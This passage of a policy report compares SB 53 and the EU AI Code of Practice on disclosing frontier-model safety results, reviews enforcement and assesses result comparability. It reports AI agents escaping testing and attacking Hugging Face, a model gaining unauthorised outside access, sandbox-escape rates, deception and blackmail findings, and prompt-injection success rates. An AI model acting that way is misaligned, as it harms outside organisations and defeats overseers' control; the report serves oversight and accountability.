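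Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the risks of releasing a model are acceptable, state the margin of safety, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The developer must also explain how it decided to release the model and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. SB 53 doesn't require an argument for release that an official could later use against the developer.

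The evidence comes under Measure 7.3. For safety tests, the developer must provide:

1. all results of evaluations "relevant to understanding the systemic risks" of the model;
2. a description of the tasks in each evaluation, how the developer ran it and how it scored the answers;
3. an account of elicitation, meaning the effort made to draw out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training;
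4. comparisons of the scores with human baselines where applicable, across versions of the model and across test settings;
5. at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any particular run that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

The developer must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers have drawn out its full capabilities. A low score means little if the testers barely tried to draw out those capabilities, and readers can't judge that effort from the score alone.

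Officials can use the samples to look for problems that the scores don't show. With xAI's faulty refusal test, for example, all five samples would have been in English. If the set were evenly divided among its six languages, a correct run would produce five English samples about once in 7,776 times, so an attentive official would probably have spotted the fault. Five samples are much weaker evidence of how often a model misbehaves. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will show it. The AI Office can request a larger set, but it needs a reason to do so.

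Measure 7.4 requires the developer to include any available reports from independent evaluators who tested the model, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. A developer that used no outside evaluator must explain why. Apollo Research's warning about the early version of Claude Opus 4 would be harder to omit under this measure than under SB 53, although a developer could again argue that a report on an abandoned version falls outside the duty. Measure 7.5 covers developments that change the wider risk, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

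An appendix requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and elicitation to at least match what the relevant kind of attacker could manage. It suggests that testers usually need at least 20 business days. It does not prescribe particular tests, and the developer is the first to judge which results are relevant.

### When the report reaches the regulator

Measure 7.7 requires signatories to give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They may redact only what national security laws require them to, which is a much stricter rule than California's redaction clause.

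The deadline is looser than California's. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report only has to cover the reasons for release (Measure 7.2) and the changes to the wider risk (Measure 7.5). The test results fall under Measure 7.3, so the regulator might not receive them until three weeks after the launch.

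After that, signatories must update the report if something materially undermines their case for release. If a deliberate change to the model would do so, they must finish the update before releasing the change. They must also send an update on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a more capable model is due within a month.

### When the public gets a summary

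Under Measure 10.2, signatories will publish a summarised version of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must describe, at a high level, the risk assessment results and the safety and security measures in place. Signatories can remove sensitive commercial information and any material that would undermine those measures.

The weakest part of Measure 10.2 is its opening condition, which requires publication only if it is necessary. In practice the developer will decide whether it is, at least at first. The condition could be read strictly, so that publication is hardly ever necessary because regulators can assess a risk from the confidential report. A more generous reading is also plausible, since assessing risks is one of the two purposes in the text and assessment improves when independent researchers see the results. The measure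 doesn't settle which reading is right. It also sets no deadline, so a summary published a month after launch could comply.

There is an exception too. A signatory need not publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer model", which is a model that compares well with a reference model on three conditions:

1. the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question;
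2. the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk;
3. the developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

The reference model must either have gone through the full process, with a Model Report at the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Claude Opus 4 was already on the market by then, so Anthropic could use it as a reference model even though it launched without a Model Report. A later model that was no more dangerous would then need no public summary. The exception should matter most for smaller and cheaper models, because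 a new flagship will normally score higher than its predecessor.

The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a model can be similarly safe for biological weapons but more dangerous for cyberattacks. Elsewhere in the chapter, Samwald and colleagues specify that a model must pass for every identified risk before the developer can skip an update. They didn't repeat that wording in Measure 10.2, although it would be odd to exempt a model from publication because it passed on one risk out of four.

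The table shows who can see what when a signatory launches a new model with systemic risk.

| Information | The public | The AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Results of safety evaluations | High-level description, if publication is necessary and no exception applies | All relevant results |
| How the developer ran, scored and elicited the tests | No duty to publish | Yes |
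| Samples of inputs and outputs | No duty to publish | At least five per relevant evaluation |
| Reasons for releasing the model | No duty to publish | Detailed justification |
| Reports by outside evaluators | If the evaluator or developer publishes them | Yes, as far as confidentiality agreements allow |

Developers can publish more than this, and Measure 7.7 allows them to deliver the Model Report "through a publicly accessible link". Independent evaluators can also publish results. After launch, signatories must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish their findings, and they can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. Those findings could well be more detailed than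 the developer's own summary, though they would appear weeks or months after the launch coverage.

### The Model Documentation Form

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) does include a fixed format, a Model Documentation Form that brings together the information required from all providers of general-purpose models. Signatories don't have to fill in the form, but they must document everything in it.

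The form has tick boxes for types of input and output, recommended word counts for descriptions, and columns showing whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Developers must report training energy use in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, and explain how they measured it. If they estimate the computing power needed to run the model, they must describe the task and hardware behind the estimate.

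The Model Documentation Form has no field for safety results. The nearest items concern acceptable uses and the methods for finding unsuitable or biased training data. Oliver and Bommasani built the form around Section 1 of Annex XI and left the evaluation results in Section 2 to the safety chapter. Measure 10.1 of that chapter requires "a detailed description of the model evaluations", which the AI Office can request, but provides no template for it. An official with the forms for two models could therefore compare their energy consumption line by line, but not their tendency to deceive or their usefulness to someone planning a biological attack.

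A safety form would be harder to design than an energy form, because deception has no agreed unit of measurement. But developers could state the model version, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on as clearly as they state megawatt-hours, and they already have to include most of that information in the Model Report.

The form isn't public either. Signatories give the AI Office items from it only on request, and each request must be limited to what is strictly necessary. Signatories must give downstream providers the items marked for them. These providers can also ask for further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and signatories must normally answer within 14 days. A company building a web-browsing assistant, for example, might ask how well a model resists prompt injection. The answer would help that company but not people who are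 still choosing a model from launch announcements.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission had no formal power to enforce these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's powers as a sequence. The Office can start by requesting documents under Article 91. If the documents are insufficient, or if the scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and can involve independent experts. Under Article 93, it can order the provider to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

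The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August 2026, sets detailed rules on access. Officials can require as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). They can also make the provider switch off logging so that it can't watch how they test its model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of an infringement. California's attorney general has no comparable powers under SB 53.

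The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Article 101 sets the same 3% maximum for ignoring a request for information, refusing access to a model, or intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", although Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for the first two offences.

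It is unclear whether the Commission could fine a signatory to the Code for failing to publish a summary. Article 101 penalises infringements of the Act, but neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires providers to publish safety results. The commitment to publish a summary appears only in the Code. If a signatory broke it, the AI Office could stop treating the company as compliant with the Code and demand other proof of compliance with the Act, but a fine for the missing summary alone would be open to challenge.

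The size of the AI Office's staff limits all of this. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 people, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

### Confidential detail or public results

Some of what the Model Report contains should not be public. Five random samples from Anthropic's bioweapons trial would be five draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. An attacker could use a full account of elicitation to get the most out of a model, and a description of a safeguard's limits to find its weak points. The report must also outline how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months, which companies would not want their rivals to see. A law that made everything public would have to require much less detail, as California's did.

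Supporters of confidential reporting can also argue that it makes developers more candid, since embarrassing results won't be reported in the press. This is plausible but uncertain. The AI Office, which reads the Model Reports, can take a model off the market, so a developer might word a bad result even more carefully for it than for the press. However, the penalty for misleading information gives developers a reason to be candid. Outsiders can't check which effect is stronger, because they would need to compare the confidential reports with the same developers' system cards.

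One argument for making results public is that outside readers find problems. They spotted both the rise in Grok 4.1's dishonesty rate and the blackmail result in the Claude 4 card. The AI Office's 72 compliance and safety staff have better access than these readers, but they also have other work, and outsiders can catch what they miss only if the results are public. Without public results, people also cannot judge the regulator's own work, and would not know if the AI Office accepted a poor justification for releasing a dangerous model.

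Because these safety results go to the regulator in confidence, they can do little to change how model launches are reported. Customers can't use a report that only officials have read to choose the safer of two models, so a developer with good results gains no sales from it. The AI Office could compare every signatory's results, but Articles 53 and 55 and the Code don't require it to publish a comparison.

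The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because some parts of a result are more dangerous to publish than others. Sample outputs and elicitation methods might help an attacker, but the test name, score, margin of error, model version and state of the safeguards rarely would. A rule could require developers to publish these safer details in a short table and send the rest to the regulator. This would add little work, since developers have to compile all of it anyway. Some might then choose tests with the public table in mind, which is a reason to let the regulator see the ones they left out.

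Companies that launch in both California and the EU are already subject to a rough version of this arrangement. SB 53 requires them to publish a summary by launch day, which Europeans can also read, while the AI Office gets the details in a Model Report. The AI Office can see whether the public summary matches the Model Report, but the fines for misleading information cover what a company tells the Commission, not what it tells customers. California's attorney general can sue over a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk but doesn't receive the Model Report that might prove the statement misleading.

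## What developers have published and how the duties have been enforced

The EU's duties have applied to new models since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026, so researchers can now examine whether developers publish safety results that they would otherwise have withheld, delayed or reported in less detail. Some company documents clearly reflect the new laws. There is much less evidence that developers publish more or better results because of them, and most enforcement so far concerns accidents during testing, not what developers publish at launch.

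### Late and missing cards in 2025

In the year before SB 53 took effect, three of the largest developers launched important models without a system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, described the release as experimental, and published a card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and published no card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card about six weeks later.

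The first two explanations would be much weaker under SB 53. Calling a release experimental doesn't postpone the duty to report unless the company can show that outsiders had the model only for testing. The law also defines "frontier model", so a company can't avoid the duty by using its own definition. But OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, and GPT-4.1 may have fallen below the law's compute threshold. A delay like Grok 4's would break the law if the developer met the revenue test.

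Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* that developers had disclosed a good deal before the laws. They searched the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of over a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the third draft of the EU Code. For most of the measures, at least five companies had already written something relevant.

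A relevant passage may be only a promise, and Stelling and colleagues say their mapping doesn't indicate legal compliance. The mapping is still a useful baseline, because a company that publishes something the Code calls for may be doing what it or several of its rivals already did in 2025.

### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

If a developer drops a test from its frontier AI framework, its next transparency report under SB 53 can leave out that test's results and still be complete. Outsiders therefore need to see how the frameworks change.

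In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much of this change developers announce. Twelve developers have published frameworks, and Zhu collected the public versions of each. Seven of the developers had at least two labelled versions. Across twelve pairs of successive versions, Zhu traced 710 commitments and recorded whether each was new, unchanged, strengthened, weakened, moved to another document or removed.

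A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what had to follow from a result. For example, weakening "must" to "may" was material, and so was dropping an item from a list that began with "including".

Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. The "silent revision rate" is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. Because many accounts are vague, Zhu calculated it in two ways:

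$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{S + P}{M}, \qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{S}{M}$$

Here *M* is the number of material changes, *S* is the number the account leaves out, and *P* is the number it covers only partly, for instance by naming a type of commitment but not how it changed.

The developers' accounts omitted 30% of the changes entirely (the lenient rate) and referred only vaguely to about another third. The strict rate, which counts both groups as silent, was 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 69%. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were less open about these. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

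Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is that the people who write a changelog may know only about the changes they intended. Omissions should then be patchy, but they should not favour good news. The second is that a company may publicly state one set of commitments but follow another, which should make unfavourable changes harder to see. The results fit the second explanation better, and unfavourable changes were harder to see in seven of the eight version pairs that allowed the comparison. Eight pairs are too few to say much about motives at any one company.

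The coding has some weaknesses. A language model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first pass, although Anthropic's own framework was among the documents. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 rows, and no second person coded the documents independently. Zhu changed 60 codes, 46 of them from "silent" to "partly announced", so the corrections mostly favoured the companies. Results from repeat runs of the model matched closely on which changes were material and somewhat less closely on which ones developers had announced.

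Developers differ in how they report revisions. Anthropic has published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every change of wording, for each revision of its main policy since version 2.2. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. Developers also altered the text of nine files but kept the same web address or version label, so two readers could have different texts of what appeared to be the same document.

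To see how much a redline adds, Zhu traced one of Anthropic's revisions in full and found five material changes, all of which the redline marks. A reader with only the changelog and version history would have missed one change and learned only part of another.

SB 53 makes developers justify material changes to their frameworks, but Zhu objects that readers also need a list of what changed. This criticism is fair, and providing the list would take little work, because a company that can justify a change presumably already knows what it changed.

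The clearest sign of the law's influence in Zhu's collection is a separate Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. In it, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. This is nearly the wording of SB 53, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have chosen it without the statute. The changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal where it hosted them, so readers can't check the changes it describes.

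Zhu's figures combine revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law's penalties also caused the weakened commitments.

### Model cards beyond the largest developers

The survey of 500 open-weight models by Chae and colleagues is more useful as a baseline than as a test of SB 53. They sampled the models on 11 January 2026, ten days after the law came into force, and many of the models are probably too small for the law to cover.

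A keyword search of model documentation found terms related to information security for 288 models, to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256, and to harmful bias for 183. Only 106 models came with an acceptable use policy, which tells users what they may not do with the model. Meta's and Google's model cards used safety terms more often, relative to their length, than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. These counts mainly show which subjects developers raise when they are free to choose.

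Chae and colleagues conclude that neither user demand nor shared custom determines what goes into a card, and that developers' choices are largely arbitrary. If they are right, voluntary reporting is unlikely to become consistent by itself. According to Zhu's summary, scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an independent rating of what developers disclose, improved in early editions and then declined. The index covers many subjects besides safety, so developers could have become less open overall while publishing more safety results.

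### Two complaints about OpenAI's launches

The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53 came about five weeks after the act took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with benchmark results showing a marked improvement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier AI framework. The launch news therefore included a safety classification, though a high rating for hacking ability is also a sign to programmers that the model is very good with code.

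*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

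OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the system card published with the model, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on proxy tests and its internal experts' judgment, but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it.

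The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

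OpenAI published its safety report on time in this case, and the Midas Project could build its complaint from public documents, which is roughly how supporters of disclosure hope the law will work. But the dispute is about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI wrote, and OpenAI supplied its own interpretation in the system card for the model at issue. If ambiguity is a good defence, developers have a reason to write vague frameworks. A court could instead treat the clarification as a material change to the framework, which would have required OpenAI to publish a revised text and a justification. California's attorney general has not said which view he takes, and his office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

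The Midas Project's second complaint, in September 2026, concerns publication more directly. It alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is correct, then more than eight months after SB 53 took effect, the public lacked the kind of result the law is meant to make public.

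Both complaints depended on a small nonprofit, the Midas Project, reading the documents closely. It also runs a site that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. California has no official whose job is to check each launch against the developer's framework, so groups like this do much of the monitoring, and they can only find breaches that show in public documents.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

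The biggest case so far by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, against a frontier developer began with an accident. He had been preparing for AI cases since at least February 2026, when he said his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Around the same time, he said his team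 was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 prohibits very similar conduct, but the complaint's caption cites only California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

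SB 53 could still become part of the case, because the unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. Bonta may have chosen other laws because SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money, and he also wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he considers dangerous.

The case also shows that launch-day disclosure can miss problems in unreleased models. The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released, so it did not owe a transparency report for them. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that OpenAI otherwise answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If a state prosecutor with a subpoena has this much trouble getting details, readers of a voluntary summary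 are unlikely to get more.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He also said the company has cooperated with Bonta's office and will continue to.

Other states and private groups have also pressured developers. In a multistate letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX through the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so private groups have to sue under a different law.

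### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission's first known use of its new powers over frontier developers also followed accidents in testing. In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that the AI Office had sent developers requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified the recipients as OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concern the attack on Hugging Face and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

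Virkkunen said the questions cover "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, reports that the AI Office sent the questions after deciding that the documents the two companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Unlike a journalist, the AI Office can demand information that a system card leaves out.

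It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. But a Model Report is due only when a developer places a model on the market, so the AI Office may never have received one for the experimental models involved.

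The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December. A spokesperson said it was "currently assessing the replies" from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources expected investigations to open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Of the five main complaints and official actions, only the Midas Project's September complaint is mainly about safety results that a developer allegedly failed to publish.

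| Who acted | Against | Main subject | Legal basis | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project, February 2026 | OpenAI | Safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | SB 53 | Public allegation, which OpenAI disputes |
| Midas Project, September 2026 | OpenAI | Unpublished risk assessments for Astra models | SB 53 | Public allegation |
| AI Office, October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Agents that attacked outside organisations | EU AI Act | Commission assessing the replies |
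| Four advocacy groups, November 2026 | Five developers | Loss of control over agents | Unfair competition law | Lawsuit |
| California's attorney general, November 2026 | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack and misleading assurances | Unfair competition and public nuisance laws | Lawsuit |

### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Even if a count of system cards from 2025 and 2026 found that late ones had become rare, that would not show that SB 53 was the cause, because several other things changed over the same period.

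Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and many other developers followed after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, well before any of these laws applied. Most large developers then signed the EU Code in 2025, so a more detailed model card in 2026 could reflect the Code, SB 53 or both. Companies also had three months to adapt between the signing of SB 53 and its start date. Anthropic's compliance framework, for example, dates from December 2025, so a before-and-after comparison split at 1 January 2026 would treat it as predating the law.

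The attack on Hugging Face changed the politics within weeks. By late August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company in that position might publish more about safety whatever the law required. The models also changed, and a system card may grow simply because the developer's model has reached a new risk category and there is more to explain.

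The studies so far don't cover the documents needed to separate these causes. Zhu excludes system cards, and Chae and colleagues use a single snapshot of cards on Hugging Face. Neither study counts the capability scores and safety results in launch announcements, so neither can show whether the balance between them has changed.

A better test would compare developers above SB 53's thresholds with similar ones just below them, before and after January 2026. But few companies are near the thresholds, and outsiders can't easily tell which side they are on. Another test would compare different kinds of results from the same developer. SB 53 requires summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk but generally not of tests for sycophancy or everyday dishonesty. Public pressure and better testing should improve the reporting of both kinds. If the catastrophic-risk sections became more complete and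 timely after January 2026 while the sections on other tests didn't change, the law would be the most likely reason.

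## When safety results from different developers can be compared

Customers can use published results to choose the safer of two models only if the results are comparable. The disclosure laws do little to ensure this, because SB 53 specifies no tests and the test descriptions under Measure 7.3 of the EU Code go to the AI Office, not to the public.

### Six conditions for a comparison

Two results are fully comparable if:

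1. both tests measure the same property, such as resistance to prompt injection;
2. the models attempt the same tasks;
3. the testers put equal effort into elicitation (drawing out what each model can do);
4. the same safeguards are on or off;
5. the testers score the answers by the same rule;
6. each developer states the uncertainty, so that readers can tell a real difference from chance.

Safety results can sometimes be compared even when the test conditions differ. If one developer tests its model with safeguards removed, and the model still gives attackers less help than a rival's fully protected model, the difference in conditions strengthens the case that the first model is safer. Readers can draw this conclusion only if both developers disclose which safeguards were on.

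Equal elicitation is the hardest condition to define. It could mean identical prompts, tools and numbers of attempts, or each developer's best effort within the same budget. Identical settings are easier to check, but they can understate the abilities of a model that works best with different tools. Best effort is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it relies on each developer trying hard to make its own model look dangerous.

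The safeguards condition matters more now that developers sell one model under several levels of protection. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A misuse test should therefore give two very different results for one model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that when Fable blocks a biology request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model, Opus 5. A tester who sent Fable virology questions could therefore end up grading Opus 5.

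Removing a model's safeguards doesn't always raise its score. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point to an OpenAI model that did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. The extra training that makes a model stop refusing may also make it slightly worse at the task.

### The same weakness reported as 5% or 40%

Suppose that two developers test whether an attacker can hijack a web-browsing model with hidden instructions, and that each attempt has a 5% chance of success against either model. One developer reports the share of attempts that succeeded, which is 5%. The other gives the attacker ten attempts at each task and reports the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. If the attempts are independent, that share is

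$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} = 1-0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If one developer reports a 5% attack success rate for a single attempt and another reports 40% for repeated attempts, the second developer's model looks eight times as vulnerable even if the two models are identical. Both figures are correct. The 5% is more relevant to a user who comes across one malicious page, and the 40% to a company facing an attacker who keeps trying.

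The formula for converting a per-attempt success rate into a ten-attempt rate assumes that every attack has the same chance of working. If 5% of the attacks in a test always work and the other 95% never do, the success rate is 5% whether each attack is tried once or ten times. A per-attempt rate of 5% is therefore consistent with any ten-attempt rate from 5% to about 40%, which is what the formula gives. To narrow that range, readers need the results for each attack, which developers rarely publish.

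The number of attempts a model gets at each task varies widely between developers' reports. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that rates AI companies on safety, compared how eight developers describe elicitation for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic reported results from five attempts on long virology tasks, OpenAI from 12 attempts on hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind from 10 to 50 attempts on cybersecurity tests. If each company counted a task as solved when any attempt succeeded, a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would score 23% with five attempts, 46% with 12 and 92% with 50.

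Time limits are another difference. For tests of machine-learning research, Google DeepMind mentioned both 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Both total about 32 hours, but the shorter runs would favor a model that is good at quick fixes, and the longer runs would favor one that is good at long projects.

### What Anthropic's sandbox figures can support

Comparisons within one company are easier because the same people can run the same test on several models. Anthropic, for example, gave its models tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Pogorelec reported at the launch in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

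A standard formula gives the approximate number of runs per model, *n*, needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two rates at the usual 5% significance level:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For rates of 3.1% and 39%, *n* is about 17, so even a small test would detect the improvement since Mythos 5. For 3.1% and 3.3%, it is about 120,000. Running both models on the same scenarios could reduce that number, but it would still far exceed the size of most safety tests, so readers should treat Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as tied. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) has a headline that is true when Mythos 5.2 is compared with Mythos 5, but not with Opus 5.5.

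A capability result from the same launch is much easier to interpret. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities each model could rediscover. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and the older Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. With that many vulnerabilities, the gap is about seven times its standard error. Pogorelec's readers could see how many vulnerabilities were tested and that Opus 5.5's safeguards were off, two of the details they would need to interpret any safety result.

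The sandbox figures don't extend to other companies' models. A rival's test would have different holes in the sandbox, different opportunities to misbehave outside it and probably a different rule for what counts. The counting rule alone can change the result about tenfold. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) report in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, Anthropic's account of its sandbox test, that recent Claude models reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases but misbehave there far less often. This suggests that the 3% figures measure what a model did with its access, not whether it got out. A competitor that counted every exit might publish 30% for an equally well-behaved model.

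Results also depend on the instructions given to the model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A cut that large would lower a 30% rate to about 1%. A company that included such a description in its test prompt could therefore report a much lower rate without having a better-behaved model.

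Two tests of the same model can give quite different results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21% (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 35%), compared with 39% in Anthropic's own sandbox test. If two companies' models differed by a similar amount on two different tests, a reader could therefore infer almost nothing about which model is safer.

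### Common formats and common tests

A reporting standard is a fixed list of what developers must state about a test and its result. It lets readers compare two reports and see where the tests differed. The scores themselves can be compared only if the developers used a common test, with the same tasks run and scored in the same way.

Safety results from different developers may not be comparable even when the tests have the same name. In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported results on some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio developed to measure how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Reed and colleagues found that the versions differed. OpenAI asked its o3 model to pick one correct answer from a list, while SecureBio's recommended method, published later, requires a model to pick out every correct answer, which is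 much harder. On the easier version, o3 tied with OpenAI's older model o1 at 59%. When SecureBio ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an increase in a dangerous ability that the easier version had apparently hidden.

The three developers also left out different details. Google gave confidence intervals for its virology result but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart of six chemical and biological tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others, which readers could not tell from the original chart. But the experts took the harder version of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one, so even the improved chart compares scores on different tasks.

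### STREAM

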